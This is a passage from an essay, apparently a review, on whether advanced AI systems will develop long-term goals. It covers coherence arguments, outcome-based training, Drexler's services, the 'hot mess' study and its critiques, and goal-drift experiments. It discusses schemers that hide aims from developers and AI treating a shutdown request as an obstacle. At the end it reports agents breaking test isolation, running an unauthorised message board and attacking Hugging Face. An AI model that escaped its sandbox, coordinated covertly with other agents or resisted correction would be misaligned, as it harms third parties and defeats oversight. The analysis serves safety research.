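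People can deal with problems as they arise only while they can still reverse what they have done. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have created a collective system far more powerful than themselves, and almost everyone doing anything in the world, counting the AI employees, would oppose rolling it back. But an AI employee without goals of its own wouldn't object to dismissal. The obstacle would then be that people needed the work done, or that the system's owners wanted to keep it.

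### Would people put up with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) examines two accounts of gradual harm from AI, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms add up until society collapses. Both describe feedback that makes matters worse, such as economic losses leading to political ones. He argues that neither allows for feedback in the other direction, where people see what is happening and organise against it. For example, a government that stopped funding schools would face protests long before its citizens became powerless.

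Jedlička thinks this makes the scenarios unlikely to unfold as described. People act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will leave people powerless could likewise produce strikes, new laws or violence years before the belief came true. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it, as well as advanced AI itself, may cause some of the most consequential disruptions.

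Jedlička is right that it's implausible the public would never react, but this doesn't show that the reaction would work. Christiano expected popular movements for reform and thought they would be badly aimed, because people would sense that something was wrong without knowing what. In Critch's scenario, people appeal to their governments, which find that they can't close the companies without a civil war. An early reaction has a much better chance of working. In the tax example, a general strike is a serious threat at the beginning and barely noticeable at the end. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a reaction, but his historical comparisons, which he offers only as illustrations, don't show how early it would come.

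### Has the goal moved somewhere else?

Even if no AI in these stories has a long-term goal, a person and an AI together may still have one. Shah raised this possibility when he considered why people would build goal-directed AI. He reasoned that people want to achieve things, so they want the combination of a person and an AI to be goal-directed, which doesn't require the AI alone to be. He added that if the AI were far more intelligent than the person, it would probably be best to leave most decisions to the AI, which might then look goal-directed as well.

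On its own, his AI that plans for one day at a time has no reason to keep a data centre overnight. But suppose it works for a firm that intends to dominate its industry within ten years. Every morning the firm tells it to hold on to what it gained yesterday and acquire a little more. The AI's short planning horizon no longer prevents a gradual accumulation of power, because the firm has a long-term goal. The AI still wouldn't resist a new instruction, so people could stop the process as long as someone at the firm was able and willing to give one.

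A firm is a fairly clear case of a goal-directed system. The philosopher Christian List counts a group as an agent if it has something like beliefs, something like desires, and the ability to act on both. A firm's accounts and forecasts are something like beliefs, its targets are something like desires, and its staff act on both. You can often predict what a firm will do in a new situation, including when a government tries to restrict it, by asking what would be most profitable. The firm would still fit List's description if AI systems replaced its staff.

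A market is only partly like a goal-directed agent. Assuming that it "wants" more production helps predict some things, such as rivals expanding when one company closes. But a market has no forecast or plan of its own, and it couldn't pretend to be harmless until regulators lost interest. Critch recommended against treating the processes he described as agents because he feared this would add confusion, although he sketched a definition for readers who wanted to do so. He thought that making AI systems care about human survival might not be enough, and that people should also reduce the pressure of competition.

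The Misspecified Goal argument may therefore still apply to firms, with the firm in place of the AI. In that case, Grace's comparison with today's corporations is less reassuring, because a corporation run by obedient AI would not depend, as today's do, on human employees who could refuse an order, leave or tell the newspapers.

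## Will advanced AI have long-term goals?

A firm that runs on obedient AI supplies the long-term goal itself, so its AI systems don't need long-term goals of their own. People who expect AI systems to have such goals anyway give different reasons. Some rely on the mathematics of consistent choice. Others think that customers will pay for AI with long-term goals, that training will produce these goals, or that AI without them couldn't finish very long tasks.

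### Money pumps

Someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple will keep paying to swap one fruit for the next. If each swap costs a penny, they will have lost three pence by the time they get back to the apple they started with. Philosophers call this a money pump because a trader can repeat the swaps and keep taking their money.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, explained that trading in circles is a "dominated strategy", because another strategy, here keeping the apple, does strictly better. Any consistent ranking of the fruits would prevent the loss. There are six ways to rank three fruits, and all six work equally well, so the argument gives no reason to prefer apples.

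Similar reasoning about gambles leads to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices between gambles obey a few consistency rules, an observer can describe it as an expected utility maximiser. Shah regarded this as a compact way of describing choices. Ten outcomes form 45 pairs, so listing an agent's choice from each pair takes 45 entries. If its preferences never go in circles, a ranked list of ten is enough. The theorem shows that ten utilities, one for each outcome, also cover its choices among infinitely many gambles. But the theorem allows any ten numbers, and whether an AI is dangerous depends on which outcomes have high utilities.

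Shah also asked people to imagine a universe with no uncertainty, in which an AI can predict everything. Most of the rules about gambles are then irrelevant. The only remaining rule is that an AI which chooses A over B and B over C also chooses A over C. He thought any argument that got from this rule alone to a catastrophe must contain a mistake. He concluded that such theorems describe how an agent with goals should choose, but don't show that an AI will have goals.

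In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher who writes as EJT disputes even the link between inconsistency and loss, arguing that no theorem shows that agents must either look like expected utility maximisers or risk following dominated strategies. Much of the disagreement concerns completeness, the rule that, given any two options, an agent must prefer one or value them exactly equally. Somebody choosing between a piano and a holiday might have no preference, and still have none if the holiday came with £10 less spending money. They could then lose £10 by swapping the original holiday for the piano and the piano for the holiday with less money. But they can avoid this by remembering what they have given up and refusing anything they consider worse than that. One critic replied that EJT needed a more compelling case against completeness. Shah's objection would hold even if the theorems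 were as strong as their defenders believe.

### Pressure towards consistency

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) accepted that an AI could be perfectly consistent without having goals in any worrying sense. She thought the more important question was whether pressure to be consistent makes goal-directed behaviour more likely.

In one of her examples, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. An observer could always excuse this by supposing that the assistant wanted exactly that sequence of purchases, as with Shah's twitching robot. But if the assistant instead wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs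 the two differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards, which gives it a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to change it, and a rival assistant without the fault would have an advantage.

Grace guessed that such changes would usually make a system more goal-directed. If a system is indifferent between trading ten blue balls for a red one, fifteen, or any number in between, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve. It is much less likely to come to prefer one peculiar series of trades. It wastes less effort once it has settled, much as a company gets further once it stops replacing its chief executive and reversing the previous one's plans.

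She didn't know how strong this pressure would be. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. It may also have no effect on a system without anything like preferences, and AI Impacts likewise describes it as acting on systems that are already at least slightly goal-directed. Shah largely agreed. He told Grace that the step from weak goals to strong ones made sense, and that he had meant to challenge the step from intelligence to having any goals at all. He thought it questionable at best that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about anything.

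Richard Ngo raised a different objection in the comments on Grace's essay. He thought a better estimate of the pressure would not help much while nobody could explain what it means for a real agent to be a coherent maximiser. He thought expected utility describes real minds about as loosely as the health points in computer games describe real people. Characters in these games die when their points reach zero, and one could prove theorems about such games, for instance that more points are always better. Real people also die if they suffer too much damage, but this doesn't mean that each of them has a number of health points.

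Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, replied that a proof that doctors should treat patients as if they had health points would be a great advance, even if it left "damage" undefined. Ngo agreed that it might help doctors decide whom to treat first. But someone who tried to maximise an artificial liver's health points would learn nothing about cells or metabolism, and Ngo thought that people who reason about AI design in terms of utilities make the same mistake. His complaint makes Grace's pressure hard to use for prediction, because we would need to know a system's preferences to say which way it will change, and she admitted that she wasn't sure what should count as a preference.

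Becoming more consistent does not make an agent care about the distant future. Some people would take £10 today over £11 tomorrow, but £11 in 31 days over £10 in 30, and they change their minds when the thirtieth day arrives. A trader could exploit this. To be consistent, they would have to discount each day's delay at the same rate, but any rate would do. An AI can be perfectly consistent and still discount so steeply that it effectively ignores everything after the next minute.

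Trade might also favour patient agents. One participant in the discussion of Shah's essay imagined an agent that offers people whatever they want now in return for everything after 2200. Somebody who discounts the future by 5 percent a year should sell a claim to £1 million in 2200 for about £200, and an agent that doesn't discount at all would consider that a bargain. Such agents could end up owning the future without tricking or attacking anybody. But this only explains how long-term goals could win out once some agents have them, not where the first such agents would come from.

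### Training that grades outcomes

The argument resumed in 2026, when Yudkowsky commented under Shah's essay that the objection missed the point. Developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour led to high scores. If the score depends on later outcomes, he argued, a system that trades fruit in circles does badly and training removes the habit, even though a preference for circular trades is consistent when applied to whole histories. He thought natural selection had, for the same reason, made animals behave as if their desires were ranked. He also cited that summer's breach of Hugging Face, which he thought AI systems would have been too incoherent to carry out if they had been preoccupied with arbitrary sequences of actions.

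Another participant replied that the case for danger requires showing first that AI systems will care about outcomes, and then that very capable systems that care about outcomes will seek power. Shah's point was that nobody can skip the first step. This participant thought outcome-based training could justify the first claim, and strongly expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But they complained that Yudkowsky had tended to assume this in his earlier writing without arguing for it.

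They illustrated the gap with a pretend stock market run by a class of teenagers. The pupils don't care how much play money they finish with, and just want the share prices to show their favourite numbers. Anyone who wanted play money could make easy profits, but nobody in the class does, so nobody takes them. Someone objected that these pupils would soon run out of money, leaving the market to traders who behaved coherently. That is right if some other traders care about money, but in this class there are none to take over. Whether AI systems will care about outcomes is the point in dispute.

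The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to, since both expected training to produce AI that cares about outcomes. But unlike a theorem, an argument based on training relies on predictions about what developers will do and how their systems will turn out, which could be wrong. For example, developers might score each step of a task by whether a person approves of it, and give less weight to the final result.

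Training could also reward outcomes without producing a system that cares about them. A program that looks up its noughts-and-crosses moves in a table can play perfectly without wanting anything. More complicated tasks would require impossibly large tables. With ten possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10^100 possible sequences, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A system that handles such tasks must contain something more compact than a table. That might be a goal and an ability to plan, or it might be a large collection of habits that usually work.

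Natural selection seems to have produced something in between. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* points out that evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet mammals value play, friendship and love for their own sake. Humans can still plan decades ahead, so a mixture of values is compatible with having long-term goals. It fits less well with the idea that selecting for one outcome produces a mind devoted to that outcome. Shah was reluctant to infer much from animals in either direction. They are the only generally intelligent agents we know of, and they all came from evolution, a blind search that developers needn't copy.

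### What people will pay for

Shah expected people to build goal-directed systems, mainly because they have more reason to leave decisions to AI as it becomes more capable.

Suppose an AI makes a decision in five seconds and a person needs five minutes to check it. A firm that checks every decision spends 305 seconds on each, 61 times as long as a rival that checks none. If it checks one decision in 100, the average falls to eight seconds. Competition could therefore end full supervision quite quickly but still allow spot checks, which may be enough if most mistakes are small.

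Goals also help an AI find solutions that people would miss. In one game, AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, made a 37th move that few human players would have considered. It found the move by looking for ways to win. Shah considered this a good argument, since goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways to exceed human performance, but he thought it worth looking for other ways. An AI might learn how people reason and then reason that way for much longer than a person could, or it might check with its user when the options are very different.

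Others have argued that we should build goal-directed AI because it would be easier to predict. Shah was baffled by this argument because, if such systems tend to cause catastrophes, building one mainly makes it easier to predict a catastrophe.

People might also want AI with long-term goals to defend the world against dangerous AI. One critic of Shah argued that this would take very sophisticated long-term plans, and that the ability to make such plans is goal-directed behaviour almost by definition. Shah agreed that AI should be able to find actions with good long-term consequences. He thought the AI would plausibly, but not necessarily, have to carry them out too.

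Most customers, however, would presumably rather have an AI that pursues their goals than one with goals of its own. An assistant that liked completing tasks for its own sake might pester its user for more of them, or create situations that required more. One participant in a separate debate about coherence thought that today's models don't do this, and expected future models to keep acting mainly on their current instructions because that is what makes them useful. This is a good reason to expect developers to aim for obedience, but their training methods may not produce it.

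### Learning to run a company

In 2019, Shah guessed that reinforcement learning was the most likely route to superhuman AI. In theory, it produces the kind of agent that the Misspecified Goal argument describes, one that chooses actions to maximise its total reward for the rest of time. But the agents people had built by then mostly repeated what had worked before and coped badly with anything unfamiliar. He therefore saw little reason to expect one to behave well for years and then turn against people, something it would never have practised.

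He also expected long training episodes to be a serious obstacle. To train an AI as a chief executive in the standard way, developers would define a score for running a company well and let the system try many approaches. If each attempt lasted five years and the system needed 10,000 attempts, training would take 50,000 years, or five years if 10,000 companies let an untrained system run them at the same time. Developers might instead train the system on shorter stretches and hope that what it learned generalised to the whole job. Shah thought it was reasonable to believe this would work, but he didn't expect it to. He thought that an AI chief executive would require some other method, and that the resulting system might not be goal-directed.

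In a later discussion, he wrote that he had doubted that simply doing more deep reinforcement learning, which uses large neural networks, would lead to generally intelligent AI. He had come to think this was more likely, which made him more inclined to expect powerful AI to be goal-directed. He thought it likely, "though not beyond reasonable doubt", that such training would produce strongly goal-directed systems.

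Training in 2026 differs from what he had described. Developers start with a language model that has already learned a great deal from text, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error what a company is. They then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a computer checks the model's results, for instance by running tests on a program it has written. People on both sides of the 2026 exchange expected developers to continue this training and extend it to longer tasks. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a week, without having had thousands of lifetimes of practice. Shah's doubt that systems would generalise from shorter training to longer work therefore looks weaker.

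His point that training is episodic still holds, because a model gets no reward for anything that happens after an episode ends. But a model could develop long-term goals if it learned a general habit of pursuing any task it is given until the task is done. If a user then gave it a five-year project, it would have a five-year goal. That goal would come from the user, though, and whether the model would give it up when asked would depend on what else it had learned.

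How deeply this training changes a model is also uncertain. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects advanced AI to be ruthless by default, discussed the change as a "thin layer" of consequentialism, a tendency to choose actions for their results. If the layer is thin, the model's behaviour still comes mostly from the human writing it learned from. More training on outcomes could thicken the layer.

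### Do long tasks require wanting things?

Nate Soares argued in 2023 that being able to do long tasks and wanting things are closely connected. In his behaviourist sense of the word, a system "wants" an outcome if it keeps bringing it about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. Long projects rarely go to plan. Suppliers go bankrupt and early assumptions turn out to be wrong, so a system that finishes such a project must be good at finding new ways to reach the same result.

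A commenter called Thane made a similar argument, but attributed coherence to tasks rather than minds. Any process that completes a complicated task has to keep many actions aimed at one result, often across several fields and over a long time. If its aim changed every five minutes, it would fail. The person who started the discussion found this plausible, but pointed out that a coherent process need not consist of coherent minds. For example, a newspaper can come out every day for a century even if none of its staff think further ahead than the next edition.

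They also doubted that becoming more capable makes a mind more coherent. People who want to get more done earn money, study or befriend the powerful, while those trying to work out what they really want might go for long walks. Some people spend their lives looking for inner harmony and accomplish little else. Another commenter replied that coherence just means not undermining your own efforts, and that by this standard highly effective people are mostly coherent, even if their desires are mixed. This second definition seems closer to what a long project requires, since an engineer can finish a bridge without having resolved whether they would rather have been a musician.

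One participant observed that a commercially useful AI would need enough coherence to keep to its task over a long period, even when others tried to trick it, for example into emptying its bank account. Some of the most worrying scenarios require an AI that can hide an aim from developers who can inspect, alter and test it as often as they like. A commercially useful AI wouldn't need that ability, and practice at long tasks doesn't obviously provide it.

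Soares's definition also covers a very obedient assistant. An assistant that books a trip despite a cancelled flight and a full hotel wants the trip in his sense, even if it would drop the plan when its user changed their mind. The Misspecified Goal argument depends on the system treating that change of mind as another obstacle. Training on long tasks may encourage this, since a system that gives up too easily will finish fewer of them. But developers can also include tasks in which the user tells the system to stop, and give it high scores for stopping.

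Another critic accepted that useful AI might have to seek power in principle, but thought that many kinds of programming agent would not need to in practice. Such an agent could understand that more power would help it finish some software and still just write the software. This seems right for ordinary software, but is less convincing for projects too difficult to complete without a great deal of money and influence.

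An AI with muddled desires might even create one with a clear goal. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, an AI with many conflicting impulses has to decide what its successor should value. It puts off most of the question and gives the successor a single aim, to make the world safe for its creator. Because the episode is fictional, it isn't evidence that this will happen, but it shows how a muddled AI could produce a single-minded one without becoming single-minded itself.

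### Dividing the work among services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler made an influential case against expecting a single AI with long-term goals. He argued that AI could exceed human ability at every kind of work without any one system doing all of it. Many separate services would each deliver a limited result with limited time and resources. The work of developing new AI services would be divided up in the same way.

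Building a hospital might go like this:

1. Several systems propose designs for a given site and budget.
2. Other systems look for faults in the designs and estimate what they would cost.
3. People choose a design.
4. Further systems order the materials, schedule the work and report problems.

An AI system that designs a hospital has finished its job once it delivers the drawings, even though the building may stand for fifty years. The system has no reason to gain control of anything for the building's sake, and people can replace it between projects without interfering with any plan of its own.

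Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without seeking power, since it finds a good route and leaves the driving to somebody else. The critic who wanted AI for protection replied that Google Maps works only with the model of the world its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system builds its own and will learn in doing so that power is useful. Having people carry out the plans might not help much either. People who follow a plan they can't understand become an extension of the AI, and those who can understand it might as well let the AI carry it out.

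There is a strong argument that a person who blindly follows an AI's plans provides no protection, but it isn't clear that this gives the AI a goal. A system can know that money is useful without wanting anything that money would help with. When people do understand a plan, their ability to refuse it provides some protection, even if they usually accept.

One drawback of dividing up the work is that somebody has to keep the parts consistent. If the ground under the hospital is waterlogged, the design, the budget and the schedule may all have to change. People can coordinate these changes, but they may be slow. An AI coordinator would have to keep the whole project on course for years, so Soares's argument would apply to it. Drexler's approach would still limit the coordinator's purpose, and developers could replace it halfway through. Whether a company would accept the delays depends on how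 much better a single system trained on the whole job would be, which nobody can settle by argument.

People could also build an agent out of a service. A system that only answers questions becomes something like an agent if a program repeatedly asks it what it would do next, given a goal and some tools, and then carries out the answer. One commenter said developers are already doing roughly this with language models. So even if services can do all the useful work, people who want an agent won't find it hard to make one.

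A service may also affect things outside its task without having any goal that concerns them. In one experiment, programs evolved to play noughts and crosses on a very large board, and one learned to make moves so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Another participant in the discussion of Shah's essay imagined how a chess program might do something similar:

1. The program examines so many positions that the computer runs out of memory.
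2. The operating system shuts down other programs to free some.
3. The chess program can now examine more positions, so it plays better.
4. Training strengthens the habit of using up the memory early in the game.

The program would have no information about the other programs. Limiting its memory would prevent the problem, if somebody thought to do it, and nothing in this example would lead the program to resist the limit.

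Byrnes's objection concerns a more distant future. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), he imagines sealing AI systems in a box and opening it much later to find the kind of progress that human civilisation made over centuries. He argues that the systems would have to be ruthlessly focused on results from the start or become so along the way, as what they learned from making progress gradually replaced what they had learned from human writing.

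Drexler's AI services wouldn't have to make progress on their own as long as people kept choosing what they worked on. But if they worked at 1,000 times human speed, they would do a century of research in about five weeks, so leaving them without human direction for a summer might already amount to Byrnes's experiment.

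## Do today's systems pursue goals over long stretches of work?

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' mistakes look like the pursuit of a goal by checking whether a model makes the same mistake on every attempt or different ones. A system that pursues the wrong goal should mostly do the same unwanted thing each time, since the same goal leads to the same action. The paper calls a system a "hot mess" if its mistakes don't further any goal.

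They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake on every attempt, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

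The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models in several sizes. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and fixed bugs in real software from SWE-bench, a benchmark that checks the fixes with automated tests. They also answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

Errors became less consistent on every kind of task as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models tend to reason for longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were much less consistent. By contrast, allowing a model more reasoning made errors slightly more consistent in every model except Sonnet 4.

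Errors were more consistent in larger Qwen3 models than in smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. Larger models were more accurate on both.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as the models grew. The larger models were better at identifying the target, but their failure to move towards it consistently made up a larger share of their remaining error.

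Averaging several answers also made errors more consistent. With o4-mini on the science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias stayed the same. If a model has a squared bias of 0.16 and a variance of 0.24, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.06, so error-incoherence falls from 0.6 to about 0.27. But an agent can't average actions such as sending an email or deleting a file.

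Hägele and colleagues took the results as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to have. They imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but causes a meltdown because it gets distracted by French poetry.

### What error-incoherence measures

Suppose a model passes a software test on 60 percent of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, its average result is 0.6, which is 0.4 below the target of 1. Squaring that gap gives 0.16 for the bias. The variance of the individual results is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Bias and variance add up to 0.40, the share of attempts that fail. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by this total, or 0.24 / 0.40 = 0.6.

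| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. If *p* is the pass rate, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*, so dividing the variance by the error gives *p*. A model that improves from 10 to 60 percent therefore looks six times as incoherent, although it is only failing less often. A model that never passes scores 0, which is supposed to mean that it consistently pursues a wrong goal, but it may just not know how to do the task.

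The measure is more informative across many tests. Suppose two models each pass half of 100 tests on average. One always passes the same 50 and always fails the other 50, so its results don't vary between attempts and its error-incoherence is 0. The other passes each test on half its attempts, so its results are unpredictable and its error-incoherence is 0.5.

The comparison between longer and shorter attempts is more convincing than the one between larger and smaller models. The longer and shorter attempts had similar success rates, so a difference in ability doesn't explain why the longer ones were less consistent. Larger models succeed more often, which alone can raise their error-incoherence.

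*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), a re-analysis published in October, reports a similar problem with multiple-choice questions. When a model gives one answer each time, the method treats its most common answer as roughly its average. If that answer is right, the bias vanishes and all the error counts as variance. A model that answers correctly 29 times out of 30 then has an error-incoherence of about 1, and so does one that answers correctly 12 times and spreads its other 18 attempts over three wrong answers. But a model that gives the same wrong answer 21 times, the right one 6 times and something else 3 times has an error-incoherence of only about 0.38.

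The original measure showed that the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made less consistent errors than the smallest. All four alternative measures in the re-analysis showed that inconsistency fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family. This is a serious problem for the claim that larger models are often more incoherent. The problem doesn't affect the main multiple-choice results for Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini in the same way, because Hägele and colleagues asked those models for the probability of each answer.

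### Can a hot mess still be dangerous?

A critic writing as RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that the study switches between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. He imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of its error is variance, so it is extremely incoherent by the study's definition, yet it hardly ever makes a mistake. He saw no reason to think such a model wouldn't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

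RobertM also distinguished a model that can't reach a target from one that is aiming at something else. He argued that the smallest models in the imitation experiment had a large bias because they were bad at the task, not because they were aiming for a different point on the surface. So he thought the experiment gave almost no evidence about superintelligent AI. He seems right that those models weren't aiming elsewhere, though the experiment may still show something about which skills come first as models grow.

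One of the researchers replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The researchers hadn't studied how often models go wrong, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. They have since revised their blog post about the study.

Another of the researchers defended the approach in the discussion under RobertM's post because they thought measured trends would predict the behaviour of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. A model that strays from what its developers intended is also safer if it strays inconsistently, because different copies won't all pursue the same wrong goal and a single copy won't pursue it for long.

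A commenter there gave a further reason that variance matters: a very competent AI with the wrong objective would know which action best serves that objective, and so should take it nearly every time. If capable models make scattered mistakes, that is some evidence that they are not pursuing a wrong objective in this way. Another commenter replied that the best action is sometimes to be unpredictable. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, so it would look incoherent if judged by the variance of its moves.

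RobertM had also complained that the study assumes there are no schemers, models that behave well in training for the sake of later goals. The researcher replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that its developers didn't want. But it would do so only once it stopped pretending, so a test in which it always gives the intended answers would have no errors to measure.

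The name "hot mess" comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the study's authors. In a small survey, he asked one group of people to rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent the first group judged an entity to be, the less coherent the second group tended to judge it. But humans do far more damage to other species than nematode worms do, even if the worms are more coherent.

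According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that the capability an entity brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. A system with 20 units of capability that applies 90 percent of them coherently brings 18 units to its goal, while a system with 100 units that applies only 30 percent coherently brings 30. So an AI could become more dangerous as its capability grew, even if it also became less coherent.

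### Long reasoning and newer models

The finding about long reasoning is the study's strongest, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may be responsible. On many of them, a short argument can make only one or two of the four answers seem plausible, but a long one could do so for almost any of them. Attempts with longer reasoning would then vary more, whichever model was answering. The correlation would still hold, but it would tell us less about how the models work.

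Hägele and colleagues acknowledged another limit. They needed right answers to calculate bias, so they used tasks with clear targets, and they believed the training objectives for these tasks were close to what developers intended. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable model may consistently learn to do the wrong thing. They worried that this kind of error would come to dominate as the others shrank, and recommended more research on flawed goals in training. Their results are therefore mainly evidence against an AI developing a stable goal that nobody trained it to have.

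They also tested frontier models from the summer of 2025, and the October re-analysis of model size covered Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Neither result shows how errors divide in systems that can finish work that would take a person a week. Later models may fail more consistently. On SWE-bench, Claude 4.5 Sonnet completed 58 percent of tasks, and 71 percent of its failures came from consistently misreading the task, according to gentic.news' *Claude 4.5 Sonnet Shows 58% Accuracy on SWE-Bench with 15.2% Variance* (2026). That article is an AI-generated summary of a study, so the figures need checking. A model can also misread a request the same way each time without having a goal that conflicts with the user's.

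### Do models use everything they have?

A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two. They defined goal-directedness as how far a model uses its capabilities towards its given goal. They tested the skills that a larger task requires, then compared the model's performance on the whole task with what it could have achieved by using those skills fully.

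Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks of unknown height. It might measure the blocks less carefully when measuring is only the first step than when it is the whole task. If the model would earn 20 points by choosing at random and 80 by making full use of its skills, a score of 60 means it has made two-thirds of the improvement it could have made over random choice.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI on four tasks and found that most weren't fully goal-directed. Prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. This suggests that the models of early 2025 didn't pursue assigned goals relentlessly. The results don't show whether the models had goals of their own, since a model could do less than it's capable of either because it has no goals or because it has different ones.

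*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes similar unevenness in a single agent. The agent did well when it had to achieve one thing to achieve another, and when the environment changed without becoming harder. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could distract it from its task.

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for goals that developers hadn't assigned. They asked models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios, then checked whether a single utility function could account for the choices. No utility function can account for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences in about a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. Larger models fitted a consistent utility function better than smaller ones did. Mazeika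 and colleagues concluded that models form increasingly coherent value systems as they become more capable, and that adjusting their outward behaviour may not be enough to control them.

This is compatible with the hot mess study, in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers to a question about disconnection on almost every attempt. (Hägele and colleagues chose that example because it was one of the most variable.) A utility function can describe a model's average choices well even when its individual answers vary. Similarly, somebody who chooses tea over coffee 55 percent of the time, and coffee over water 90 percent of the time, can have a stable ranking even though you often can't predict their next drink.

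The more important limitation is that Mazeika and colleagues measured what models say they prefer, and a model could learn a consistent set of opinions from human writing without ever acting on them. A consistent ranking of outcomes also does not show that the model cares about the distant future, or that it would keep its preferences if given a different task. Evidence about what models do when their preferences conflict with instructions would be more useful for assessing the Misspecified Goal argument.

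### Losing sight of the goal

Agents that start with the right goal may drift away from it. In *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a user of coding agents complained that they often lose sight of the original request among the smaller requirements that follow. The user predicted that this causes most of the inconsistency in long work, and proposed testing this by reminding the agent of its goal just before it makes a bad decision. If the agent then decides well, it had lost track of the goal, but if it makes the same decision, the bad decision had another cause.

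*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a more controlled experiment, in which agents traded shares. Each agent received a goal at the start and then came under pressure to pursue a competing one. Some shares suited the first goal and others the second, so an agent told to favour clean energy, for example, should buy the solar company's shares and not the oil producer's. An agent drifted through action if it bought the wrong shares or saved money it should have invested. In some versions, the agent had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one, and it drifted through inaction if it kept shares that served only the temporary goal.

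All the models drifted from their goals to some degree. The best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal over more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a novel. Drift became more common in longer sessions, as agents increasingly copied patterns from earlier in the session.

In this experiment, the agent may have kept its old shares out of habit, by copying its earlier behaviour, which doesn't require it to care about anything. Observers could easily mistake such a habit for the resistance to changing goals that Bostrom predicted.

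Later models still perform worse in long conversations. Philippe Laban and colleagues gave models from GPT-5 onward the same information either in one message or spread over several. Spreading it out reduced performance by as much as 33 percent, compared with 39 percent for earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On some programming tasks the loss was only 10 to 20 percent. The study tested whether models could follow a task as it emerged, so it is weak evidence about whether an agent with clear instructions will keep to them for days. An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence on that.

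### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark whose tasks require an agent to break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve data as proof. Tens of thousands of agents were supposed to work in isolation, but many found a way to communicate, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, the AI company.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives this sequence of events:

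1. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible. By the benchmark developers' own estimate, nobody can exploit 30 to 40 percent of the programs in the way the task demands.
2. On 8 July, one agent with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.
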